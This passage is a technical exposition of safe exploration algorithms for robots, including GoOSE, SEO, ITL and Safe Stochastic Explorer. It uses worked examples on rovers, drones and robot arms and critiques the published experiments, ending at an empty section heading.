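Only cell 0 is certified at first, so the executor measures it. The lower bound of 1.2 certifies two cells on each side. The executor then looks for certified cells that could certify cell 4. Cell 2 qualifies because its upper bound of 2.0 leaves a margin of 1.0 over a distance of two units. If the measurement at cell 0 has lowered cell 1's upper bound to 1.8, cell 1 also qualifies, with a margin of 0.3. Cell 2 has the wider interval, so the agent passes cell 1 and measures cell 2. Cells −1 and −2 would need upper bounds of 2.5 and 3.0 to support cell 4, so the executor ignores both.

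The reading at cell 2 certifies cell 3 with a margin of 0.1. If cells 1 and 3 now have upper bounds of 1.3, only cell 3 could still certify cell 4, so the agent measures cell 3. The result rules out cell 4, because 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.3. The proposer then has to name another cell. If it picks cell 3, the agent can try it immediately.

GoOSE has taken three readings and made three moves. SafeMDP would measure all seven cells from −3 to 3, which would take 21 moves if it alternated between the two sides. But GoOSE has learned very little about the left-hand branch. If the proposer selects cell −4 next, the agent has to go back and take the readings it skipped, so how much exploration GoOSE saves depends on how many different places the proposer selects.

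### What the theorem and its corollary guarantee

GoOSE's main theorem makes the same kind of assumptions as SafeMDP's, but uses the kernel to measure the distance between states. The Lipschitz constant then equals $B$, the limit on the roughness of $q$, so the designer has to supply one unknown limit instead of two.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every state the agent visits is safe, whatever priority function the designer chooses and however bad the proposals are, because the agent only visits certified states. Bad priorities and proposals make the agent take more readings.

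The theorem also limits how many readings GoOSE can need. By some round $t \le t^*$,

$$\bar R_\epsilon(S_0) \subseteq \hat O_t \subseteq \hat S_t \subseteq \bar R_0(S_0),$$

where $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$ is again the largest region that a cautious explorer with accuracy $\epsilon$ could certify. At this point the possibly safe set lies inside the certified set, so the executor has already certified anything the proposer can still name.

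The limit $t^*$ comes from counting readings at each state. If the agent has measured a state $n$ times by round $t$, the interval there is at most $\sqrt{C\gamma_t\beta_t/n}$ wide, where $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ readings could give about $q$ and $C$ depends on the noise. After roughly $C\gamma_t\beta_t/\epsilon^2$ readings, the interval is no wider than $\epsilon$ and the executor never measures that state again. Multiplying this count by the number of states in $\bar R_0(S_0)$ gives the total. The argument doesn't depend on the order of the readings, so it covers every priority function but cannot show that a good one helps. The bound has the same form as SafeMDP's, and the evidence that GoOSE needs fewer readings comes from experiments.

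The theorem does improve on SafeMDP's very wide confidence intervals. It uses a later result by Chowdhury and Gopalan, which sets the number of standard deviations at

$$B + 4\sigma_n\sqrt{\gamma_t + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)},$$

where $\sigma_n$ is the noise level. Suppose the noise is a tenth of the largest prior standard deviation, $\gamma_t$ is 50 and $\delta$ is 0.05. The formula then gives $B$ plus about 2.9. At the hundredth reading, SafeMDP's formula would give more than 2,500 with the same values. An executor could work with the new figure if $B$ is small, but the designer still has to know $B$.

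A corollary applies to deterministic proposers, which always make the same proposal from the same observations. For such a proposer, there is a set $S$ between $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$ and $\bar R_0(S_0)$ such that the agent tries the same states it would have tried if the operators had given $S$ to the proposer at the beginning. This is easiest to see for a proposer that picks the highest-scoring state available. A state that scores highest in a large set also scores highest in any smaller set that contains it, so the struck-out states do not affect the remaining choices. If the original algorithm is proven to approach the best value of $f$, the proof carries over to the safe region, and the process requires at most $t^*$ safety readings.

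### Safe optimisation against SafeOpt and StageOpt

Turchetta and colleagues first tested GoOSE on problems without travel, where the agent can try any certified setting at any time. The proposer was GP-UCB, a standard algorithm that picks the setting with the highest upper confidence bound on $f$. They compared GoOSE with SafeOpt and with StageOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and three colleagues presented in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018). StageOpt expands the certified set until it has estimated the safety values at the edge to a chosen accuracy. It then searches inside the set for the best value of $f$, also using upper confidence bounds.

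The test functions were random draws from a Gaussian process, 40 on a line of 200 points and 10 on a 25-by-25 grid. The score was the average regret, the average gap between the best value in the safely reachable region and the values at the points tried. Safety readings counted towards the total number of evaluations. GoOSE's regret fell faster than that of SafeOpt or StageOpt. The difference was larger on the grid, where the safe region has a longer edge and the other two methods take more readings on parts of the edge that are irrelevant to the best setting.

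For simplicity, the experiment used the same function for the objective and for safety. This favours GoOSE because the best points are then also the safest. There is little benefit in proposing points near the safety limit, where the two rival methods take most of their measurements. In many real problems, the most rewarding settings lie close to the limit, and the executor would have to learn much more of the safe region's boundary.

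### Finding a safe path

In the other experiments, the agent had to find a safe path to a fixed goal. There was no proposer, so only a modified priority function guided exploration. For each uncertain state $x$, the executor makes an optimistic estimate of the distance from $x$ to the goal, multiplies it by a factor greater than one, and adds the distance to a neighbour of $x$ through certified ground. The state with the lowest total gets the highest priority. The factor encourages the agent to find some path early. If a safe path exists within the region that the executor can learn, the theorem guarantees that GoOSE eventually finds the shortest one.

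The synthetic experiments used 800 grid worlds, 100 for each of eight sizes from 20 by 20 to 90 by 90 cells. A Gaussian process with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1 generated the safety value of each move, so about 73 per cent of moves were safe on average. SafeMDP needed about 2.5 times as many readings as GoOSE to find a first path.

The Martian test used 16 square maps with sides of 100 to 150 cells, each cell 10 metres across. Each map had four pairs of start and goal, for a total of 64 scenarios. The slope limit was 25 degrees, as in the SafeMDP experiment, but here it applied downhill as well as uphill. The table gives the averages that Turchetta and colleagues report, as a share of SafeMDP's figures. SEO is a competing method that also takes the goal into account.

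| Measure | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Readings before the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of travel during exploration | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computation time per round | 37.8% | 518% |

SafeMDP is a weak baseline here because it cannot use the goal, so a large saving over it was expected. It is still the natural comparison because it is the earlier method that guarantees complete exploration. The savings were larger on the Martian maps than on the synthetic worlds, which Turchetta and colleagues attribute to the Martian maps' greater size.

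The executor also had some advance knowledge of each site, because the experimenters had tuned the kernel on 1,000 noisy measurements taken at random places on each map. They suggest that satellite images could supply such data in practice. This partly answers the reviewer's question about how to choose SafeMDP's kernel settings in advance, though satellite images would not help a robot inside a collapsed building.

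### Why SEO travels less

GoOSE travelled about 18 times as far as SEO, even though it took fewer readings. If SafeMDP drove 100 kilometres in search of a path, GoOSE would drive 12.7 kilometres and SEO 0.7.

SEO is the method that the earlier comparison of reward-seeking methods called by its original name, SafeExpOpt-MDP. Wachi, Sui and colleagues designed it, in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes*, to learn about safety only where this might lead to more reward. Before each move, the agent computes two values for each certified state it could enter. The pessimistic value is the future reward it could collect if every uncertain state were unsafe, and the optimistic value assumes that they are all safe. The agent moves to the state with the highest weighted average of the two. The paper's experiments used equal weights, so a neighbour with a pessimistic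 value of 10 and an optimistic value of 12 would score 11, and one with values of 6 and 20 would score 13. The agent would choose the second, accepting a lower pessimistic value for the chance of more reward.

For the path-finding test, Turchetta and colleagues scored each state by its distance from the goal, so SEO was penalized for every step it spent far from it. SEO plans one move at a time from the agent's current position and takes a detour only if the benefit outweighs the added penalty. GoOSE instead picks the most uncertain of the useful states anywhere in the certified set, and its priority function does not depend on the rover's current position. Turchetta and colleagues say a designer could easily fix this by lowering the priority of states far from the agent, but they did not test the change.

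SEO's guarantee is much weaker than GoOSE's. Wachi and colleagues prove that after enough steps the agent's estimates approach a weighted average of the best optimistic and best pessimistic values, but they leave a useful limit on the number of steps to future work. The result also doesn't imply that the agent will find a safe path to a particular goal when one exists. SEO never sends the agent to a state just to take a reading there, so the agent may never collect the reading needed to certify the path as safe. The GoOSE paper does not report how often this happened in the 64 scenarios.

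SEO's journeys are short, but it needs more computation because it has to solve two planning problems before every move. On the Martian maps, it took about 14 times as long per round as GoOSE. For a real rover, driving is slow and risky and the onboard computer is modest, so these figures don't clearly favor either method.

### Where the experiments leave the theorem

All the GoOSE experiments used $\beta = 3$ instead of the value from the theorem's formula. They also omitted the Lipschitz constant, because it is hard to estimate for an unknown function, and used only the confidence intervals to define the certified set and the expanders.

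If the intervals are valid, the executor can drop $L$ and remain safe, because a lower bound above zero is enough to show that a state is safe. But the proof that it eventually certifies the whole reachable region relies on the Lipschitz rule and no longer applies. Fixing $\beta$ weakens the safety guarantee itself, since the theorem no longer shows that the intervals are valid. Turchetta and colleagues state that this choice "ensures safety in practice" and explores more efficiently than the theoretical one. However, the experiments mainly measure GoOSE's efficiency, and the paper does not report how many safety violations occurred in any of them, so readers cannot check the safety claim against the results.

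Conference reviewers of Turchetta and colleagues' paper mostly praised the idea of wrapping an unsafe algorithm in a separate safety test. One asked how much computation it takes to maintain the two sets. The paper reports only times relative to SafeMDP's, which don't show whether the method could run on a rover's hardware.

The GoOSE paper suggests that goal-directed exploration could benefit methods for safe learning in continuous state spaces, such as those in earlier work by Berkenkamp and others. Another reviewer raised a more serious point about this claim, wanting to see the benefit either in the guarantees or in an experiment. The published paper shows it in neither. Its theorem covers a finite set of states, and its worst-case bound does not improve when the proposer has a narrow goal.

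### Learning about all the promising settings at once

GoOSE works on one proposal at a time, and the proposer cannot choose another until GoOSE has certified or ruled out the current one. Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024) criticise this design in *Transductive Active Learning*. Suppose that at the start, with little information, the proposer names a poor setting too far from the certified set for a few readings to rule out. GoOSE will typically keep measuring until the intervals at all the starting states are narrower than the tolerance, and those readings provide no useful information about the good settings. Andreas Krause co-authored both this paper and the GoOSE paper.

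GoOSE separates the settings the agent may sample (the certified set) from the settings it tries to learn about (the target set $A_n$). The target set contains every possibly safe setting that could still be the best one, meaning that its upper bound on $f$ is at least as high as the highest lower bound among the certified settings. For example, if some certified setting is sure to score at least 5, a setting that can score at most 4 drops out of the target set, and the agent stops taking readings to learn whether that setting is safe.

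The method, called ITL, then takes the reading that is expected to reveal the most about all the targets together:

$$x_n = \arg\max_{x \in \hat S_{n-1}} I(f_{A}; y_x \mid D_{n-1}).$$

Here $f_A$ is the unknown values at the targets, $y_x$ is a reading at $x$, and $D_{n-1}$ is the data so far. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A variant, VTL, picks the reading that most reduces the total variance at the targets. Both methods can choose a reading that helps only after several further steps, whereas GoOSE considers only states that could immediately certify one of its targets.

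Hübotter and colleagues compared the methods on a one-dimensional problem, a two-dimensional one and a simulated quadcopter. In the two-dimensional problem, the safe region was an island, and the agent had to find the best view of a coral reef without entering the water. GoOSE concentrated its readings on the promising side of the island, as intended. On the one-dimensional problem and the quadcopter, its method for expanding the certified set failed. Hübotter and colleagues also observe that GoOSE does not always need fewer samples than SafeOpt, though the 2019 experiments suggested otherwise.

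This comparison tested a different version of GoOSE from the one in the 2019 experiments. It certified settings with the Lipschitz rule instead of the confidence intervals Turchetta and colleagues used, and it ranked targets by distance from the proposal instead of path cost. The Lipschitz rule accounts for some of the difficulty. A single constant has to cover the steepest part of the safety function, which makes the executor too cautious everywhere else. The constant implied by the theory is also usually so large that the certified set can hardly grow. SafeOpt has the same weakness, and even with the true constant it converged much more slowly than ITL on the one-dimensional problem and the quadcopter. GoOSE with confidence intervals might have done better, but it would still look only one certification ahead.

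The task in the quadcopter test was to tune four control parameters while keeping the drone at least half a metre above the ground. An ordinary optimisation method that is allowed to break this constraint while searching did so in an average of 1.6 of its first 50 trials. ITL and VTL did not break it in any of 25 runs. They used a $\beta$ of 10, which is much more cautious than the 3 used in the GoOSE experiments, and their simulated flights lasted only three seconds.

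The Lipschitz rule also can never certify a safe region on the far side of an unsafe strip, whatever the constant, because when it certifies a setting from a reference point, it certifies everything on the straight line between them. Hübotter and colleagues demonstrate this with a safety function that has three separate safe humps. Their kernel encodes the fact that the function repeats, which lets ITL learn about an unvisited hump from readings on the others, but SafeOpt never finds that hump.

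A drone's software can jump to such a setting, but a rover would have to drive across the unsafe strip to get there. All the head-to-head tests by Hübotter and colleagues allow such jumps, so they do not show that ITL would beat GoOSE at finding a path over rough ground. GoOSE is also limited on that ground because it assumes that every action takes the rover exactly where the map predicts, with no allowance for wheel slip.

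## When movement is random: Safe Stochastic Explorer

A rover on loose gravel may aim for one patch and skid onto the next. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledged in their 2016 paper that movement is not deterministic in general, but they treated all uncertainty about the environment as uncertainty about the safety function. Under that assumption, a route along the rim of a crater is as good as any other, as long as every patch on it is certified safe.

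Safe Stochastic Explorer, a 2026 extension of GoOSE, drops the assumption that movement is deterministic. It still separates the proposer from the executor, but $f(x,a)$ is now a random state with a known probability distribution, so the agent has to learn only the safety function. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) addresses the harder problem of learning the random movement itself while keeping the system inside regions already known to be safe.

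Moldovan and Abbeel objected to safe sets under random movement because a state that is acceptable to visit once may be too dangerous to visit a hundred times. Safe Stochastic Explorer has versions for grids and for open ground. The grid version avoids this problem by allowing no risk from movement, so a skid can't take the rover anywhere dangerous, however often it passes.

### Three conditions for a state

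A state must itself be safe. The executor checks this as GoOSE does, using the confidence bounds and the Lipschitz constant. This gives one set of states under the pessimistic bounds and a larger one under the optimistic bounds. $I$ denotes either set.

The agent also has to be able to return from the state. In GoOSE, one safe path back to the certified set $S$ is enough. Random movement may take the agent off that path, so it needs a way back from every state it could end up in.

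The last condition is safe arrival. An attempt to reach a state may leave the agent in a neighbouring one, so every state it might end up in has to be safe and have a way back. SafeMDP and GoOSE require only a safe path to the state.

States that pass all three tests on the pessimistic bounds form the new certified set, and those that pass them on the optimistic bounds form the possibly safe set. The executor then uses GoOSE's rule to choose its next measurement. It plans a route assuming each action has its most likely result, and replans if a skid takes the agent off course or the next move could take it outside the set of states from which it can return safely.

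### How repeated pruning finds the return set

The calculation starts with an operator that adds states to a target set $T$:

$$r(T, I) = T \cup \{x \in I : P(f(x,a) \in T) > 0 \text{ and } P(f(x,a) \in I) = 1 \text{ for some } a\}.$$

The operator adds a state if some action there has a chance of reaching $T$ and no chance of leaving $I$. The executor starts with $T = S$ and applies the operator until it adds no more states. The result, $\bar r(S, I)$, contains every state from which the agent might return to $S$ without risking an exit from $I$.

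"Might" is too weak for a guarantee. A skid can leave the agent in a state that belongs to $I$ but has no way home. The executor therefore throws out the states that failed and runs the whole calculation again, with the survivors as the only permitted landing places:

$$I_0 = I, \qquad I_{k+1} = \bar r(S, I_k).$$

It stops when a pass removes nothing.

Suppose a rover stands on a firm north-south road that is already certified. Three rows of gravel lie to the east, labelled A, B and C from north to south, each three cells long. All nine cells are safe in themselves, but a crater runs along the southern edge of row C. The rover can drive east or west on the gravel, and east onto it from the road. Each of these moves has a 20 per cent chance of also sliding the rover one row south. It can drive north only on the road, and it can always stand still without sliding.

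| Row | Road | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | certified | passes all tests | safe return, no safe arrival | removed in pass 3 |
| B | certified | passes all tests | removed in pass 2 | removed in pass 2 |
| C | certified | removed in pass 1 | removed in pass 1 | removed in pass 1 |

If the rover always went where it was aimed, all nine cells would count as safe. Because it can slide, the first pass removes row C, where any drive may end in the crater. The first pass keeps cell B2, since a drive west from there lands on B1 or C1, and both are safe in themselves. But one in five of those drives puts the rover on C1, where it must either stay for good or take a 20 per cent chance of ending in the crater. The second pass no longer permits a landing on C1, so it removes B2.

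Cell A3 remains after the second pass because driving west from there lands the rover on A2 or B2, and B2 was still permitted when that pass began. Stopping after two passes would leave the rover with a 4 per cent chance of sliding twice on its way home from A3 and ending up on C1. The third pass removes A3, and a fourth changes nothing.

The rover can return safely from cell A2, because driving west takes it to A1 or B1, and it can get home from either. But A2 fails the arrival test, because the only way to reach it is to drive east from A1, which may end on B2. The certified set therefore grows by only two cells, A1 and B1.

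If the gravel were one row deeper and one cell longer, the calculation would need one more pass. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (2025) describes a similar algorithm for problems in which the transition probabilities are uncertain, and gives an example in which the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of states.

### Why the pruned set is the right one

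Computer scientists who verify random systems have long used the same nested calculation. *Bounds for Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* (Doyen and van den Bogaard, 2022) describes its result as the largest set of states from which the agent has some chance of reaching the target and no risk of leaving the set before it does. From any state in this set, the agent reaches the target with probability 1. Because there are finitely many states, the chance of success on each attempt is never below some fixed positive minimum. A failed attempt leaves the agent inside the set, where it can try again, so the probability that every attempt fails shrinks to zero. The trip can take very long, but its expected length is finite.

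The pruning also never removes a state from which some strategy is certain to reach the target. Doyen and van den Bogaard prove that from any state outside the final set, every strategy has a probability of at least $\alpha^n$ of never reaching the target, where $n$ is the number of states and $\alpha$ is the smallest nonzero transition probability, so no strategy can guarantee that the rover gets home from A3.

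The tests depend only on whether a landing is possible, not on its probability, so the table above would be the same if the rover slid once in a million drives. This makes the designer's job easier in one way, because they only need to list the possible landings. But leaving out a single possible landing can void the guarantee, and including every conceivable accident may rule out every move.

### The version for open ground

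In continuous space, the agent can land at any point, and the method models its error as a normal distribution around the intended point. Because a normal distribution has no outer limit, any move could end anywhere under this model. The grid version allows only moves that are certain to be safe, so applying its rule would exclude every move.

The continuous version replaces that demand with a bound on the safety value at a random landing point. For each point, the executor takes the widest spread of any move that aims there. It then combines the uncertainty about where the agent will land with the uncertainty about $q$, and calculates a mean and a standard deviation for the result. The exact distribution has no usable formula, so the method treats it as normal. The calculation works only with a particular bell-shaped kernel, the radial basis function, which is the kind used in the earlier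 track example. The point passes if

$$\mu_{\text{land}} - \beta\,\sigma_{\text{land}} \ge 0.$$

Suppose the rover aims at a point where $q$ is 3, and $q$ falls by 2 for every metre towards the crater. If the landing error in that direction has a standard deviation of half a metre, the safety value at the landing point has a standard deviation of 1. With $\beta$ at 3, the lower bound is zero and the rover may go there. If the model's estimate of $q$ also has a standard deviation of 0.75, the combined standard deviation is 1.25 and the bound falls to −0.75, so the rover has to aim further from the edge.

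The agent also passes through all the points between one stop and the next. If $q$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the worst case is that it falls at that rate for half the step and rises again for the other half. The executor therefore requires a value of at least

$$\frac{L\,d_{\max}}{2}$$

at both ends, where $d_{\max}$ is the length of the longest step. For a rover on ground where the slope changes by at most half a degree per metre, a four-metre step requires a margin of one degree. Shorter steps need less margin but more planning.

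The continuous version no longer guarantees that the agent can get back. A sampling-based planner scatters points over the ground and links them into a graph, and the executor extends the certified set outward along the links, checking only that each arrival is safe. The rover should therefore stay out of danger at every step, but it may drive somewhere from which it cannot continue.

Moldovan and Abbeel's objection also applies to this version again, because each move may now carry a small risk and the total risk depends on how many moves the agent makes.

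### Lowering beta when the agent is stuck

A strict bound can leave the executor with no state worth measuring while the goal is still outside the certified set. The method can optionally relax the bound in this case. Each time the executor finds no state worth measuring, it multiplies $\beta$ by 0.99 and tries again, down to a floor of 1.45. Starting from 3, the value in the GoOSE experiments, $\beta$ reaches the floor after about 72 reductions.

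If the safety value follows a normal distribution, a state that barely passes at $\beta = 3$ has a 0.13 per cent chance of being unsafe. At $\beta = 1.45$, the chance is 7.4 per cent, more than fifty times as high. Most states that pass do so by a wider margin, so their chance of being unsafe is lower.

However, landing values may not be normally distributed. Suppose 90 per cent of landings have a safety value of 5 and the other 10 per cent fall into a narrow pit with a value of −3. The mean is 4.2 and the standard deviation is 2.4. At $\beta = 3$, the lower bound is −3.0, which rules the move out. At $\beta = 1.45$, the bound is 0.72, which approves the move despite its 10 per cent chance of a violation. For a distribution of any shape, the chance of falling below the bound can be as high as $1/(1+\beta^2)$, which is 10 per cent at $\beta = 3$ and 32 per cent at $\beta = 1.45$.

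The relaxation also lets the goal affect the safety test. In GoOSE, a bad proposal wastes time but cannot loosen the test that a state has to pass. Here, the test becomes weaker when the executor cannot show that a goal is reachable, which is just when the evidence has proved insufficient. Safe Stochastic Explorer suggests that the software could instead report the lower $\beta$ to a person, who would weigh the goal against the risk before the agent moves.

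### Tests on simulated ground

The developers built eight simulated maps, each a square with sides of 20 units, scattered with hazards such as craters and quicksand. With the sign reversed to match the convention used here, the safety function is

$$q(x) = 4 - \sum_i \frac{1}{\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2 + 1/c_i},$$

where $x_i$ is the centre of a hazard and $c_i$ is its peak strength. Each hazard counts only within a cutoff radius. With a peak of 20, a hazard on its own gives a safety value of 3.05 at a distance of 1 unit, 0.67 at half a unit and −16 at the centre. Readings therefore give plenty of warning. However strong a single hazard is, $q$ falls below zero only within half a unit of its centre, though neighbouring hazards can add up to a larger danger zone.

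In the grid experiment, the cells were a quarter of a unit apart. An action succeeded with probability 0.35 and otherwise carried the robot diagonally to one side or the other. The experiment compared Safe Stochastic Explorer with a version of GoOSE adapted to check its next intended state before moving and plan again if that state looked unsafe. Each method had 80 trials, with the same random seeds.

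| Method | Reached the goal | Violation | Average states explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted GoOSE | 35% | 65% | 564 |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% | 1,747 |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance. It is also expected, because GoOSE was not designed for a robot that misses its target most of the time. A GoOSE agent that stayed one cell farther from ground that might be unsafe would have been a stronger baseline, since no slip in this experiment moved the robot more than one cell sideways.

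A method with a true violation rate of 3.7 per cent would still complete 80 trials without a violation about one time in twenty, so the 80 violation-free trials do not show that the rate is zero. All 80 also used the same eight maps, which makes them weaker evidence of safety on unfamiliar terrain than trials on 80 separate maps would be.

The developers count a higher number of explored states as better because it shows how long the robot kept going. But for a method that always reaches its goal, a longer search is worse. Adapted GoOSE has a lower count mostly because of runs that ended in a violation.

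The continuous experiment used the same maps with steps of half a unit. The landing error had a variance of 0.1 in each direction, or a standard deviation of about 0.32 units. The simulation cut the error off at three standard deviations, or 0.95 units, so it could be almost twice as long as the intended step. Each method ran 425 times. The "Neither" column shows the runs in which the robot stayed safe but did not arrive.

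| Method | Reached the goal | Violation | Neither | Average states explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted GoOSE | 41.8% | 49.8% | 8.4% | 172 |
| Adapted GoOSE, relaxed β | 48.24% | 51.29% | 0.47% | 180 |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.35% | 6.82% | 22.83% | 267 |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, relaxed β | 88.47% | 9.88% | 1.65% | 321 |

The strict version of Safe Stochastic Explorer failed to finish 97 of its 425 runs. Relaxing $\beta$ cut that number to 7, which suggests that most of the stalled robots had run out of ground they could certify as safe and were not physically trapped. The change added a net 77 arrivals and 13 violations. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a violation does. It may well be worthwhile for a warehouse robot that bumps a shelf, but probably not for the only rover on a planet.

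Part of the rise in violations comes from longer runs, because the relaxed version kept exploring where the strict version had stopped. If we estimate the total states explored by multiplying the number of runs by the average explored per run, the strict version had about one violation per 3,900 states, the relaxed version about one per 3,200, and adapted GoOSE one per 345. The relaxed version was therefore only modestly more dangerous than the strict one per state explored.

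The violation rate of 6.82 per cent is still much higher than in the grid experiment. The developers attribute the violations and failed attempts mainly to poor settings of the Gaussian process. That is plausible, but an operator in new terrain has no sure way to find good settings beforehand. The landing errors were also much larger relative to the hazards than in the grid experiment, and the executor relied on an approximate bound. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each factor mattered.

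Neither experiment tested what happens when the designer is wrong about the movement. In the continuous runs, the executor assumed a variance of 0.1025, which is within 3 per cent of the true value of 0.1, but a real operator would seldom know wheel slip that accurately.

A further study raised the noise variance incrementally from 0.1 to 0.3 and repeated each test with three settings of the kernel's lengthscale, the distance over which the model treats $q$ as similar. The executor's noise setting matched the noise level in each test. As the noise grew, the strict version became too cautious to reach many of its goals, although its violations rose more slowly than those of adapted GoOSE. The relaxed version reached the most goals overall and had fewer violations than either form of GoOSE.

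Two of the three lengthscale settings came from densely sampling each map before the runs began, including ground the robot could not yet have visited safely. Even with these samples, the automatic fit produced lengthscales so short that the model grew uncertain as soon as the robot moved away from its data, so the developers lengthened them slightly to make the third setting.

### Objects that move when the robot touches them

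A robot arm reaching across a crowded shelf has to push some containers aside without tipping them over. The containers look alike, but one may be nearly empty and another heavy at the bottom. Safe Stochastic Explorer treats this as the same exploration problem. The arm is the agent, the far side is the goal, and safety depends on how far each container tilts. Because the arm cannot predict how a container will respond to a push, the method models this uncertainty as random movement.

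Once a can has slid ten centimetres, the Gaussian process's earlier readings no longer describe the space around the can. The method therefore records the arm's position relative to the object, so a push on the left side of the can looks the same in the data wherever the can stands. Each object has its own Gaussian process, and a position counts as safe only if it is safe for every object.

This works when the table surface is uniform and objects do not affect one another. The model does not account for one can knocking over another. The overlap of the safe sets can also shrink as objects move, so a route that was open when the arm went in may be closed when the arm needs to come out.

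Tilt is also an awkward safety measure. It is zero until the arm touches something and may then rise quickly, so readings taken in free space give no warning. The developers added a term for closeness, which grows as the arm approaches an object and reaches 5 on contact. With the sign reversed,

$$q = 23 - \text{tilt in degrees} - \frac{1}{1/5 + d},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the object, and the lowest value among the objects counts. On contact, this leaves room for 18 degrees of tilt. The extra term gives the model a smooth slope to learn from, but it is the same for a heavy can and a light one. It warns the arm that an object is near and says nothing about whether that object will fall.

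The simulated arm moved in one-centimetre steps at a height of 15 centimetres, among containers 20 centimetres tall that weighed between 0.25 and 5 kilograms. The 55 trials covered 11 arrangements of one or two rows of containers, with barriers that stopped the arm from going round them. All the methods used the relaxed $\beta$, and adapted GoOSE also used the object-centred model.

| Method | Reached the goal | Violation | Neither |
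|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted GoOSE | 20 of 55 | 28 of 55 | 7 of 55 |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, assumed variance 0.000175 | 45 of 55 | 2 of 55 | 8 of 55 |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, assumed variance 0.0002 | 42 of 55 | 0 of 55 | 13 of 55 |

In square metres, these variances correspond to errors of about 1.3 and 1.4 centimetres, slightly more than one step of the arm. Here the designer chooses the variance to represent unknown physics, and a larger variance made the arm more cautious. The difference between two violations and none is too small to show that the second setting is safer.

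Treating not knowing how an object will move as randomness has another weakness, which these trials did not isolate. Random errors tend to cancel over many steps, but errors from a heavy can do not, because it resists every push in the same way. The Gaussian process can learn from the tilt it observes, but the assumed movement distribution does not improve with experience.

The hardware tests used a Franka Emika Panda arm with a spatula attached, and Pringles cans that the developers had filled with varying layers of rock and foam. A camera tracked markers on the cans to measure their tilt. The arm reached the far side both when the cans were well apart and when they were close together, and it kept every can within its tilt limit. A second controller that moved straight toward the goal knocked cans over. These tests show that the software can run on a real arm, but they don't establish a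 failure rate, and a controller that ignores safety is a much weaker baseline than the adapted GoOSE used in the simulations.

### What the designer has to supply

Safe Stochastic Explorer requires three things to be known before the agent starts: the Lipschitz constant for the grid version, the settings of the Gaussian process, and the amount of randomness in the movement. The paper argues that these need not be accurate, because cautious values preserve safety while reducing performance. That holds for each of the three, but the effects of caution add up. A high Lipschitz constant, a short lengthscale and a wide landing distribution all shrink the certified set. Even with nearly exact knowledge of the noise, the strict continuous version left more than a fifth of its runs unfinished.

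Choosing the grid's cell size involves a similar compromise. Small cells require more computation, while large ones require the designer to allow for a bigger change in safety from one cell to the next. In the continuous version, if the lengthscale is too long, the model underestimates the uncertainty about ground unlike any the agent has measured, and the agent may then take an unsafe action.

Computation also limits how long the agent can keep learning. The computation a Gaussian process needs grows with the cube of the number of readings, so ten times as many readings take about a thousand times as much work. In large spaces, discarding redundant readings only delays the problem. Modelling how objects push one another would add their relative positions to the input, and the developers expect the extra dimensions to require even more computation.

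## A safety policy trained before the goals are known

A neural network can handle many more inputs than a Gaussian process, and its running time doesn't depend on how much data it was trained on. But that data usually has to include failures. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) collects those failures in a simulator, where they do no harm. There, the agent first learns a *safety policy*, whose only objective is to avoid danger. The designers then freeze this policy and train a separate *goal policy* to reach target positions. At every step, a switch selects which of the two policies controls the agent.

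The method assumes that the agent moves the same way everywhere. A drone tips over the same way in every corner of a room, so a policy that can level it in one corner should also work in the others, wherever the drone is headed. The paper compares this to hikers, who can cross unfamiliar ground because they already know how not to fall.

Here the proposer draws a random target at the start of each episode. The safety policy and the switch form the executor, which finishes learning before the first goal arrives, whereas GoOSE's executor learns about safety on the way to each goal.

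Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In the cart-pole task, a cart on a track has to keep a hinged pole upright while moving to a target position. In the other, a four-rotor drone has to fly to a target point in a room. Leaving the permitted range, for example by letting the pole lean more than about 23 degrees, counts as a mistake and ends the episode. Both systems fail if the controller does nothing, so the emergency stop that some other methods assume would not help.

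### How long to recover, and how close to failure

A *safety critic* is a neural network that estimates how close the agent will come to failure after taking a given action in a given state. The method trains two kinds, and both predict what would happen under the safety policy.

The time critic estimates how many steps the safety policy would need to regain a safe posture. For the cart-pole, this means a nearly upright pole, almost no movement, and a cart at least 0.2 metres from the limits of the track. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every step in the safe posture and 0 otherwise, and each step into the future reduces a reward's weight by a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99. If the safety policy reaches the posture after $T$ steps and stays there, the total return is

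$$G = \gamma^T + \gamma^{T+1} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T = \frac{\ln\big((1-\gamma)G\big)}{\ln\gamma}.$$

For example, if the critic predicts a return of 60 and the highest possible return is 100, then $T$ is ln 0.6 / ln 0.99, or about 51 steps.

This estimate is least reliable near the point where the pole can no longer be saved, which is where accuracy matters most. Just past that point, the true number of steps is infinite, but a pole leaning slightly less may need only a few. A neural network is a continuous function, so it smooths out this jump. If the true returns on the two sides were 90 and 0, the network might predict 55 for the pole that can't be saved. That converts to about 59 steps, which makes the pole look recoverable.

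The reachability critic covers this gap by estimating the lowest safety value $q$ that the agent will pass through. In these tasks, $q$ falls linearly from 1 in the middle of the permitted range to 0 at the limits. The track limits are 2.4 metres either side of the centre, so a cart 1.2 metres from the centre has a position value of 0.5. The pole's angle has its own value, and $q$ is the lower of the two. Because $q$ changes gradually, the critic can give low values to states near a known danger even if the agent has never visited them.

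### The reachability update

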